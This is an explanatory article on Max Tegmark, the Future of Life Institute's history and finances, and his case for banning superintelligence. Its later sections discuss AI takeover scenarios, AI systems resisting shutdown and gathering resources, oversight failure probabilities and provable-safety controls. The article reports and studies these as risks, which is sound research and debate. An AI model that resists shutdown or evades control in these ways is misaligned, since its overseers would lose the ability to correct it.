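# Max Tegmark: his leadership of the Future of Life Institute and his views on AI risk

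## Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute since 2014

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years before turning to machine learning in the 2010s. In March 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly from advanced AI. His co-founders were Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark. He led the institute as president for more than a decade and now chairs its board. His central claim is that nobody should build superintelligent AI until people know how to control it.

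Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, including developing AI. Companies sometimes define it differently. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves open whether the system could help build its own successor. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want, and alignment research was the first work FLI funded.

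### From research grants to campaigning

FLI opened in 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. It became well known in January 2015 through a conference in Puerto Rico, where researchers from universities and companies tried to identify the research most likely to make AI beneficial. In an open letter circulated there, FLI called for such research but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it.

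Musk then gave $10 million for what FLI calls the first academic grants programme in AI safety. The first round, in 2015, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Some teams studied how a machine could learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour. Others worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, or on keeping autonomous weapons under human control. FLI itself stayed tiny. In the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* for the years before 2021, no officer drew a salary and annual contributions never passed $3.3 million, so Musk's $10 million cannot have reached FLI's accounts as a single payment.

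In January 2017 FLI brought researchers and executives to Asilomar, in California, and afterwards published 23 principles for responsible AI development. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, signed them. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. The signatories set conditions on how people should build superintelligence but did not address whether anyone should build it at all, which is the question Tegmark now presses.

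FLI was already campaigning by then, mostly about weapons. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons. In 2018 it drafted a letter calling for laws against such weapons, and Musk and the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed it. FLI also rallied scientists behind the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The larger change came after 2021. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023), a largely volunteer group with a handful of staff then began turning into an international organisation. Its main target was the European Union's AI Act. In August 2021 FLI sent the European Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as GPT-3 that can serve many different uses. Slovenia, which then held the EU presidency, proposed to leave those systems out of the law. FLI kept lobbying, Tegmark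 testified before the European Parliament, and in May 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for the developers of general-purpose systems. FLI takes a good deal of credit for this, and an outside reporter, Bordelon (2024), wrote in the Politico article *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that FLI's lobbyists helped to get rules on foundation models into the Act.

FLI then published its best-known open letters, the pause letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. By July 2026 the institute's *Our people* page listed 38 staff, 20 of them in policy, including a labour organiser and liaisons to the United Nations and to American state governments. A "faith liaison" works in the team that imagines possible futures. Although the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, the same page still carries a passage from the institute's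 earlier period stating that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research.

FLI's grants have grown, and their recipients have changed. In 2022 it announced its first fellowships for young researchers working on existential risk from AI, eight for doctoral students and one for a postdoctoral researcher. Many of the grants in its 2024 tax filing, republished on the site Siviq, went to groups working on policy and governance, including $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. A collaboration with a Berkeley centre that does technical alignment research got $365,000.

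### The money

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that someone had apparently sent him only days before. FLI had owned $2.4 million at the start of that year. Its spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the gift ultimately came to $665.8 million.

The usual figure of $665 million is a valuation of the coins, and FLI sold them for less. In its tax filing for 2021, FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from selling Shiba Inu, the gift brought in about $542 million. The table gives FLI's accounts in millions of dollars, from its tax filings and, for 2025, its audited statements.

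| Year | Contributions received | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

In its accounts for 2022, the Future of Life Institute reported $372.7 million in grants and a $150.8 million loss on investments. The annual report for the same year gives total spending of only $4.4 million because it counts just FLI's own activities. Much of the grant money went to recipients close to FLI. Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to nonprofits that mainly manage assets and to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which the giver recommends grants.

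One of these is the Lightcone Foundation, which started in 2022. Its first tax filing, on Siviq, shows that it received $162.6 million from related organisations that year. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant-seekers, identifies this sum as FLI's grant to establish Lightcone. Tegmark was president of Lightcone's board, and the other members were Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. According to Cause IQ, a sister body that starts new organisations, the Future of Life Foundation, received a further $25.0 million in 2022. That leaves a large part of the $372.7 million harder to trace, though the donor-advised fund presumably accounts for some of it.

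Lightcone now returns the money to FLI as FLI needs it. According to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, Lightcone gave it $45.2 million that year, and all other donors together gave about $37,000. FLI's own balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to how much it can spend. Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, which would cover a little over three years at the 2025 rate unless its investments grow or another fund adds to it.

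This mainly gives FLI freedom from fundraising. On its *Finances* page, FLI promises not to accept money from governments, Big Tech or any company trying to build AGI, and it can afford to keep that promise. In 2025 it spent $26.7 million on grants, $5.0 million on staff and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The media and outreach spending alone exceeded everything FLI spent on its own activities in 2022. FLI spends less on lobbying because American law limits lobbying by charities of its kind, with a cap of $1 million a year in FLI's case. It spent $180,000 lobbying Congress on AI safety in 2023 and paid $277,827 in lobbying fees in 2024.

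Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon that she worried about such groups' influence over lawmakers who do not understand the technology well. She also argued that the licences FLI wants for AI developers could entrench the leading companies. Cumming answered that FLI's efforts "pale in comparison" to what Big Tech spends against regulation. This is a fair reply to the worry about influence, but it does not address the argument about licences, since a small lobby can still ask for a rule that favours incumbents.

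FLI's independence from donors also means almost nobody outside the institute can hold it to account by withholding money. Its board still consists of the five founders, two of them married to each other, and some of the same people sat on the board of the foundation that funds it. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and in DeepMind, now part of Google. FLI says that he is one of five voting directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy, and that no other donor has a say in its positions.

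### President, then chair

Tegmark is now chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Judging by dated web pages, Anthony Aguirre succeeded him as president at some point between late April 2025 and April 2026. Many biographies still call Tegmark president, the latest dated one being SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a speaker's page from a conference on AI in Singapore, dated 26 April 2025. By April 2026, FLI's *Anthony Aguirre* page was headed "President and CEO", although the biography underneath still called Aguirre executive director. The staff page of July 2026 and TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026), a profile from August, both give Tegmark's title as "Founder and Chair".

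Work at FLI had shifted from Tegmark to Aguirre before their titles changed. Lightcone's filing for 2022 lists Tegmark as working 39 hours a week for related organisations, and FLI paid him $466,421 that year. FLI's filing for 2024 still lists him as president, but working 16 hours a week, compared with 38 for Aguirre, and paid by a related organisation instead of FLI.

Aguirre now heads the staff, who draft FLI's policy positions. Tegmark chairs the board, which checks those positions against the institute's mission. He is still a professor at MIT. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* page, his recent safety research is on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and on "guaranteed safe AI", the search for ways to prove that a system will behave safely. He remains the institute's best-known voice and meets lawmakers and advisers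 from both American parties.

### Two disputes

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper, and that Tegmark had signed the letter of intent. Tegmark's brother had written for the paper. Tegmark replied that FLI learned of the paper's positions only through its background checks, some months after the offer. He said FLI rejected the grant because of those positions, long before any journalist contacted it. FLI added that it finds antisemitism, white supremacy and racism despicable and would never knowingly support a group that espoused them.

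Both sides agree that FLI made the offer and that the foundation never got the grant. Awkwardly for Tegmark, FLI put its intention in writing before it looked closely, even though he was its president and had a family connection to the outlet. That looks like carelessness in an institute whose procedures had not kept up with its assets, and nothing in the public record suggests sympathy for the paper's politics.

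The second dispute grew out of a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company in 2024 over its move away from nonprofit control. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the company's restructuring, including FLI, asking about their funding and their dealings with Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas that October, saying the company had reason to ask who was paying its critics. FLI called the subpoena retaliation for its demands for oversight of AI companies.

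FLI does have ties to Musk, who paid for its first grants, was still on its scientific advisory board in early 2022, and signed the pause letter a year later. The Wall Street Journal (2026) profiled Tegmark in January 2026 as a physicist who had appealed to both the pope and Musk over AI safety. But donors other than Lightcone gave FLI only about $37,000 in 2025, so Musk cannot have been funding its work directly that year. FLI also lists his company, SpaceXAI, among those whose money it refuses, and a prohibition on superintelligence would bind SpaceXAI as much as OpenAI.

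OpenAI could fairly have asked about a less direct link. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that also received a subpoena, had filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. FLI's filing for 2024 lists Encode among the projects it funded, though by then FLI's money almost certainly came from Buterin's coins.

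## Why he expects people to lose control of superintelligence

Tegmark set out his reasoning at length in *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular book published in August 2017. In outline, he argues that intelligence does not depend on biology, so machines can in principle have more of it than people. Once machines can design better machines, they may improve very fast. A machine far more intelligent than people will reach its goals even when people want something else, and almost any goal gives it reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. He concludes that people who build such a machine before they know how to give it the right goals should expect to lose control of it.

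He still argues this way in 2026, but he is now much less open to the idea that machines might be in charge.

### From bacteria to self-improving machines

The book's title refers to three stages of life. In the extract published in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, Tegmark defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He leaves cells out of the definition so that it can cover machines. A living thing copies information. For example, a bacterium that duplicates its DNA creates no new atoms and only arranges existing ones in the same pattern.

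He then sorts living things by how much of themselves they can design. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution produced both their bodies ("hardware") and their behaviour ("software"). A bacterium that swims towards sugar did not learn to do so. People are Life 2.0, because evolution produced their bodies but they learn most of what they know. Their DNA could not hold all that knowledge, since Tegmark estimates that it stores only about one gigabyte, while the brain's connections store about 100 terabytes. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well, and Tegmark wrote that many researchers thought AI might produce it within the century.

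Machines can reach that stage only if intelligence can run on something other than a brain. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, which doesn't specify what kind of thing has the ability. In *Substrate-Independence*, a short essay from the same year, Tegmark (2017) compares computation to waves. Physicists can study a wave's equations without knowing what substance it travels through, and the same computation can likewise run on very different machines.

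A hostile reviewer in New Left Review accepted that any universal computer can run the same computations as any other, but denied that this supports Tegmark's idea of an intelligence that "needs no body, only an internet connection". The reviewer wrote that many AI researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. That doubt was reasonable at the time. It looks weaker now that models trained mostly on text write software and prove theorems, though robots still lag behind.

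The next step in Tegmark's argument is self-improvement. He takes it from the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. *Life 3.0* opens with a story about this process, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, and by two in the afternoon it has reached version 5.0 and the team is awestruck.

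Prometheus is soon earning about a million dollars a day from small online jobs. It then makes animated films, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months of the launch of the Omegas' film site. It also designs new technology, which engineers around the world build without knowing who invented it. The Omegas use their news channels to win people's trust and then to start changing their opinions. Parties that follow the Omegas' programme win elections, and an alliance of their companies gradually takes over the work of governments. Throughout, the Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and run much of its code inside sealed virtual machines. At the end, one group of people runs the planet, and Tegmark does not say what they mean to do with it.

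In the book's opening scenario, the machine, Prometheus, never escapes, and the danger lies in the power it gives to whoever controls it. But as New Left Review notes, Tegmark thought Prometheus would escape their control sooner or later.

Robin Hanson, an economist and long-standing sceptic about sudden AI takeoff, found the timetable unbelievable. In his review *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, published on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that Prometheus becomes superhuman at its core task within hours, without vast amounts of hardware or data, while no other team on Earth comes close. Hanson argued that this would require some simple, undiscovered design that makes a machine better at intelligence in general before it gets good at anything in particular. People do not learn this way, since students mostly pick up specific skills and struggle to apply them even to a slightly different exam question.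 Technology has also mostly improved gradually, and leading teams have usually had only modest leads. Hanson complained that, in a 350-page book, Tegmark supports his premise with little more than a suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found.

Tegmark's defence in the book is partly that nobody knows enough to rule out a fast takeoff, and he also discusses slower ones. He argues too that the usual way of making technology safe, by learning from accidents, stops working once a single accident could outweigh all the benefits. People invented fire first and the fire extinguisher later, he says, but they invest more in the safety of nuclear reactors than of mousetraps because learning from reactor accidents would do too much harm. Hanson thought nuclear reactors were a particularly bad example because, in his view, excessive precaution had arguably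 killed nuclear power.

The speed of AI progress has so far fit Hanson's view better. AI has improved over years, using enormous amounts of data and hardware, with several companies close behind one another. But AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors, as Good expected. The rest of Tegmark's argument also does not require the change to take only days, because a machine that overtakes people over ten years still ends up ahead of them. A slow takeoff mainly gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

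### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

Tegmark's best-known claim in the book is that the risk comes from competence, not malice. *Friendly AI*, another extract (Tegmark, 2017), compares humanity with ants. People who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants, but they want the electricity and the ants cannot stop them.

Tegmark's explanation of why a machine would end up in conflict with people builds on a 2008 essay by Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. A system with almost any final goal is more likely to achieve it with more hardware, better software and a more accurate picture of the world, and less likely to if somebody switches it off or replaces the goal. Self-preservation and gathering resources are therefore useful subgoals whatever the final goal is.

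Tegmark illustrates this with a computer game in which a robot's only task is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot isn't programmed to care about itself, but it can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has reason to avoid bombs. It also has reason to explore, because there may be a shorter way to the pasture, and if it explores thoroughly it can find a potion that makes it run faster and a gun to shoot the wolf. By the same logic, a superintelligence whose only goal was to play Go well would have reason to turn the Solar System into a computer. One whose only goal was to minimise harm to humanity would resist shutdown, because people would do each other more harm without it.

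Yann LeCun, who opposed Tegmark in the 2023 Munk Debate, has long rejected this reasoning. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals but engineers don't have to give to machines. Tegmark had already responded to the evolutionary objection in 2017 with his example of the sheep robot, a machine designed with a benign goal that acquires the same subgoals anyway.

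The reply is effective against the claim that only evolved creatures would seek power. Because the game contains no limits, the reply is less effective against LeCun's further point that engineers would build limits into such machines, as they do into others. Tegmark's warning concerns a single open-ended goal "with no constraints". He and LeCun therefore disagree about whether people can write limits that hold against a system much better than people at getting around them.

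Tegmark thinks nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence share people's goals. He divides the problem into three parts: getting an AI to learn those goals, adopt them and keep them. Learning them is hard because people leave most of what they want unsaid. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible does not want to arrive carsick and chased by police. Some of FLI's first grants paid for work on inferring such preferences from behaviour, but the same behaviour can have many explanations. An AI that sees a firefighter run into a burning building might conclude that she wanted to rescue someone or that she was cold.

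He thinks getting an AI to adopt people's goals is harder, because the AI is at first too limited to understand what they want and later too powerful to let them change its goals. In 2017 he feared that the period in between might last only days or hours, but it has lasted longer. Today's language models understand unstated preferences fairly well, and their developers can still retrain them or switch them off. But a model can understand what people want without adopting it as a goal, and developers have no reliable way to check whether it has.

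The AI would then have to keep the goals. Omohundro's reasoning suggests that it would, since a system that lets its goals change is less likely to achieve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, based much of his hope for "friendly AI" on this reasoning. Tegmark is not convinced. An AI built to get as many souls as possible into heaven might learn enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls, which would make its goal meaningless. He also asks readers to imagine that ants had created them to build better anthills. Someone with human intelligence would probably soon find other interests. If he is right, developers could solve the first two problems and still lose control later, which makes his position more pessimistic than the argument he started from.

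### From twelve futures to a "new species"

Still, Tegmark did not conclude in 2017 that rule by machines had to be a disaster. He described twelve possible outcomes and invited readers to choose among them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, FLI's summary of the list (Conn, 2017), describes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that runs society under strict rules, an arrangement most people think is good. In the "enslaved god" scenario, people keep a superintelligence confined and use what it invents. Under "conquerors", machines get rid of humanity. Under "descendants", machines replace people gently, and people view them much as parents view a child who outdoes them.

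Tegmark had doubts about the gentle version even then. In passages that Hanson quotes, he says it differs from conquest only in how the machines treat the last human generations, and he wonders how anyone could be sure the likeable robot children were not pretending. But he did not settle the question, and the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked the public which of the futures they preferred.

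The book spent two weeks on the *New York Times* hardcover bestseller list, and Barack Obama named it among his favourites of 2018. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, wrote in *Nature* that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with its premise. Critics were less enthusiastic about its invitation to choose a future. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer called the invitation noble but naive, and the reviewer for *Publishers Weekly* noted that Tegmark asks for research on controlling superintelligence while admitting that control may be almost impossible. Tegmark has since dealt with that tension by asking people not to build superintelligence until they can control it.

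His tone was very different in October 2026, when he told the physicist Brian Keating in an interview that people should think of superintelligence as a new species and not simply as a tool. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reported the interview in Ukrainian. He said that a species is basically something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can copy itself. This is almost exactly his 2017 definition of life, which he was now using as a warning. He added that robots more capable than people could clear land, build factories and make more robots. Then he asked whether people would still be in charge on Earth and, if not, why they should agree to that.

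Tegmark now focuses less on the idea of a benevolent AI dictator. He told Keating that people keep horses because they are useful or pleasant to have around, but destroy ants that get in the way. In his example, robots decide to cover California with data centres, and people try to stop them from demolishing houses. The robots might treat the people as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence. Tegmark also complained that those who say people will always stay in charge never explain how they would control billions of machines that think faster, know more and share what they learn almost instantly.

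That is a fair challenge, but today's AI systems are far from being a species because they depend on people to reproduce. An AI system can copy its software, but the copies still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with electricity. The comparison with a species becomes apt only when machines can do all of this without human workers. It also doesn't show what such machines would want, so Tegmark still needs the argument about goals.

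### The Compton constant

Tegmark has tried to get people to put a number on the probability of losing control, as they do with the risks of other dangerous technologies. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-wrote at MIT, says that American regulators require fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. AI developers have no comparable standard.

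The paper proposes a quantity for such a standard, the Compton constant, which is the probability that an attempt to keep a superintelligence under control fails. It takes the name from Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project that built the atomic bomb. According to a story that the paper calls apocryphal, Compton and his colleagues calculated before the Trinity test of July 1945 that the chance of the explosion igniting the atmosphere was below three in 100,000, and Compton supported the test on that basis. Engels and colleagues consider a method of control in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. In simplified experiments, they estimated that this would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time against a considerably stronger system.

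Even a small p matters if people have to take the risk repeatedly. If a new risk arises at every interval τ, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the probability of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If people run the risk once a year for ten years, the chance of keeping control throughout is about 35% when p = 0.1 (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) and about 90% when p = 0.01. If they run it only every two years, the chance with p = 0.1 rises to 59%. The paper therefore recommends that policymakers consider how often people run the risk as well as how large it is.

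The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the trials are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Systems will get stronger, which should raise p, and safety methods may improve, which should lower it. The trials may also be correlated. Suppose it is equally likely that the method of control works, making p 0 every year, or that it has an unnoticed flaw, making p 0.2 every year. The average p is still 0.1, but the chance of keeping control for ten years is about 55% instead of 35%.

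A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p. Compton's group could calculate the risk from the physics of nuclear reactions, but AI researchers have no such theory. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that informed guesses range from negligible (Yann LeCun) to 10–20% (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) to high enough to make loss of control the default outcome (Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton).

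Tegmark thinks a race to AGI would end in loss of control of Earth with a probability above 90%, but people often misquote this figure. *The Guardian* reported in May 2025 that he had made calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The number seems to come from a post on X that spring, in which he gave his personal judgement of what would happen if the race continued. It is not the probability of human extinction, and it did not come from the experiments in the paper, which leaves estimating the constant to future research. It is also not an annual risk, because using it that way in the formula would give a one in ten billion chance of keeping control for a decade.

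### Proof instead of trust

Tegmark has a technical proposal for getting p close to zero, which he and Omohundro set out in the 2023 paper *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. People would specify in a formal language what a system must and must not do. A powerful AI would then write the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A small, simple checker would verify the proof, and the hardware would run only programs with a valid proof.

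Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and even a dishonest AI cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. People would therefore not need to trust the AI that wrote the program, or even understand it. Neural networks are too complex for direct proofs of this kind, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark's research on mechanistic interpretability addresses this step, but so far researchers can do it only for small networks with simple tasks.

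Tegmark and Omohundro were right to bet that AI would make proofs much less laborious to produce. In 2023 the labour was an obvious objection to their approach, since researchers had needed around 20 person-years to build and verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of some 10,000 lines. The objection is much weaker now, because in 2026 AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of new results that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to prove.

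A proof that an AI is safe also requires a precise specification of what "safe" means. Mathematicians can usually state a theorem in a few precise lines before anyone proves it, but nobody can state "do not harm people" that way. Tegmark's 2017 examples of this problem were the self-driving car and King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A valid proof could have shown that Midas's wish had come true, even though the wish left out what he really wanted.

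Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, argued that the physical world makes this worse. A proof covers only a model of the world, and for the threats that matter most, nobody has a good enough model or enough data for it. For example, engineers could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that it will never make anything harmful, they would need to know what every possible sequence does in a human body.

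Tegmark and Omohundro respond by including the hardware in the proof, for instance with chips that erase their cryptographic keys when sensors detect tampering. Narrow guarantees like this look achievable, and some are directly relevant to control. Engineers could specify, and perhaps prove, that a chip stops within a second of receiving an authorised command, but they could not prove that the system running on the chip would never talk the authorised person out of sending it.

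## Why he says nobody can win the race, and what he would do instead

In spring 2023 Tegmark began telling interviewers that the companies and countries competing to build superintelligence were in a "suicide race". He argues that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that whoever builds one without knowing how loses along with everyone else. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), an essay for TIME, called the competition "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" He rejects his opponents' usual comparison to an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser and America therefore needs to beat China.

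### How much depends on control

The conclusion holds only if developers probably won't solve the control problem before somebody builds the machine. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a government values winning the race and keeping control at 100, today's balance of power at 80, domination by a rival at 30 and loss of control at 0. Let q be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If no rival is building one, going ahead is worth

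100 × (1 − q)

which is better than 80 only if q is below 20%. Tegmark thinks q is above 90% in an unregulated race, so going ahead would be worth less than 10. A government that put q at 10% would go ahead.

The calculation changes if the rival is going to build it anyway. Staying out is then worth 30 × (1 − q). Racing, with an even chance of finishing first, is worth 65 × (1 − q), which is more than staying out at any q below 100%. So a government could accept that the race will probably end in disaster and still have reason to join it. Tegmark answers that racing makes disaster more likely because both sides will cut corners on safety. If racing raised q from 50% to 80%, it would be worth 13, while staying out would be worth 15. He also expects the rival to hold back out of self-interest.

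### Against the entente strategy

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) attacked a strategy that Dario Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, call the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that the adversaries would eventually give up competing, and that this might lead to an "eternal 1991".

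Tegmark objects mainly to scaling up AI. He argues that if the West does it, China almost certainly will too, and being ahead will then determine only which side loses control of its machine first. He points out that Amodei agrees that machines smarter than people could take over, and merely predicts that their makers will keep control.

A country with a long lead could stop short of superintelligence and use the lead to work on safety, but the American lead is not long. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on Amodei's latest proposals, Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

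Tegmark spends most of the essay defending the premise about control. Forecasts for AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, while alignment had turned out harder than many researchers expected. Companies mostly trained language models not to say harmful things, which Tegmark compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AGI to be under control too. This reasoning is a little hasty, since a company might withhold a plan that was unfinished or that revealed how its models work. But two years later Amodei, too, was asking for more time to work on alignment.

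Tegmark's own research might eventually undermine his argument that nobody can win the race. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on using AI to write code with a proof of correctness, Tegmark (2025) reported that success at verifying code automatically had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. He also conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the more of its knowledge people will be able to extract as code, which would make superintelligence easier to control. He still said in the talk that developers were closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it.

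Tegmark argues that governments, including China's, will regulate AI out of self-interest, as they did when they began testing drugs and aircraft. Once America and China each had safety standards, they would have an incentive to harmonise them and press other countries to adopt them, so that companies could not move somewhere with looser rules.

Tegmark gave an example in a late 2025 podcast debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark said Musk had told him about meeting senior Chinese officials in spring 2023. Musk warned them that a superintelligence built in China would run the country instead of the Communist Party, and many of them looked unhappy. Within a month, Tegmark said, China issued its first AI regulations. The story is second-hand, and China already had rules on recommendation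 algorithms and deepfakes by then. The argument that the party's leaders want to stay in power is more persuasive, but this will deter them from building superintelligence only if they think they would lose control of it.

### Tool AI and the two camps

Tegmark's alternative to the entente is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and use to accomplish specific goals. He includes self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He also counts today's military AI, since commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. He claims that AGI would add little for now to what such tools can deliver, and that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for a safe version.

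Some readers of the essay complained that most people think of a tool as something that does not act on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include an independent agent as long as somebody could control it. They thought the proposal amounted to "build AI safely". Tegmark replied that an AI would not qualify without a quantitative guarantee of control, which the company would have to supply. Another reader worried that a harmless assistant could tell its user how to build a dangerous AI. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants too.

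These replies are consistent, but they make it harder to believe that tool AI would keep most of the benefit. No company can yet give a quantitative guarantee for a general-purpose language model, so a strict regulator might approve AlphaFold but reject the chatbots and coding agents that people already use.

Since 2025 Tegmark has also described the AI safety community as two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should do it first. Camp B does not want to race. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction, as did many people in Camp B. Tegmark later invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Statement on Superintelligence,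 and none did.

He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding law. That quickly became outdated. Marcus reported in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that Hassabis wants a standards body to test frontier models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for selling the models in America. Amodei now wants binding law as well.

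### From a pause to a regulator

In the pause letter of March 2023, FLI asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not call for an end to all AI development, though people often remember it that way. TIME made that mistake and had to print a correction, which also changed the reported number of signatures from 3,000 to more than 30,000. No pause followed, and Tegmark noted that neither Altman nor Hassabis had agreed to one and that commercial and geopolitical pressure prevented any company from pausing alone.

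In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a six-month pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a good objection to pausing for alignment research. But Tegmark also wanted the time for safety standards, which governments could have started writing whatever the models could do, although six months would not have been long for that either.

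The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports its development. At least 71,390 people have signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI did not say who would judge the scientific consensus or how the ban would be enforced. Tegmark says he left the statement vague on purpose. He wants people to agree broadly that there should be a ban before legislators work out the exact wording, as happened with laws against child pornography.

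His most concrete proposal is a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. He told Fortune (2025) that he wanted "an FDA for AI", and complained that the American AI industry is less regulated than sandwiches. A company would estimate the harms and benefits of its system, and independent experts with no money at stake would decide whether to approve it. Low-risk tools would face few rules or none. For the riskiest systems, the rules would cover development as well as sale, because a company could lose control of a system it had never sold. Research that could start a pandemic is already regulated in this way.

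| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would decide | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | FLI wanted a verifiable pause but gave no method; inspectors could look for very large training runs |
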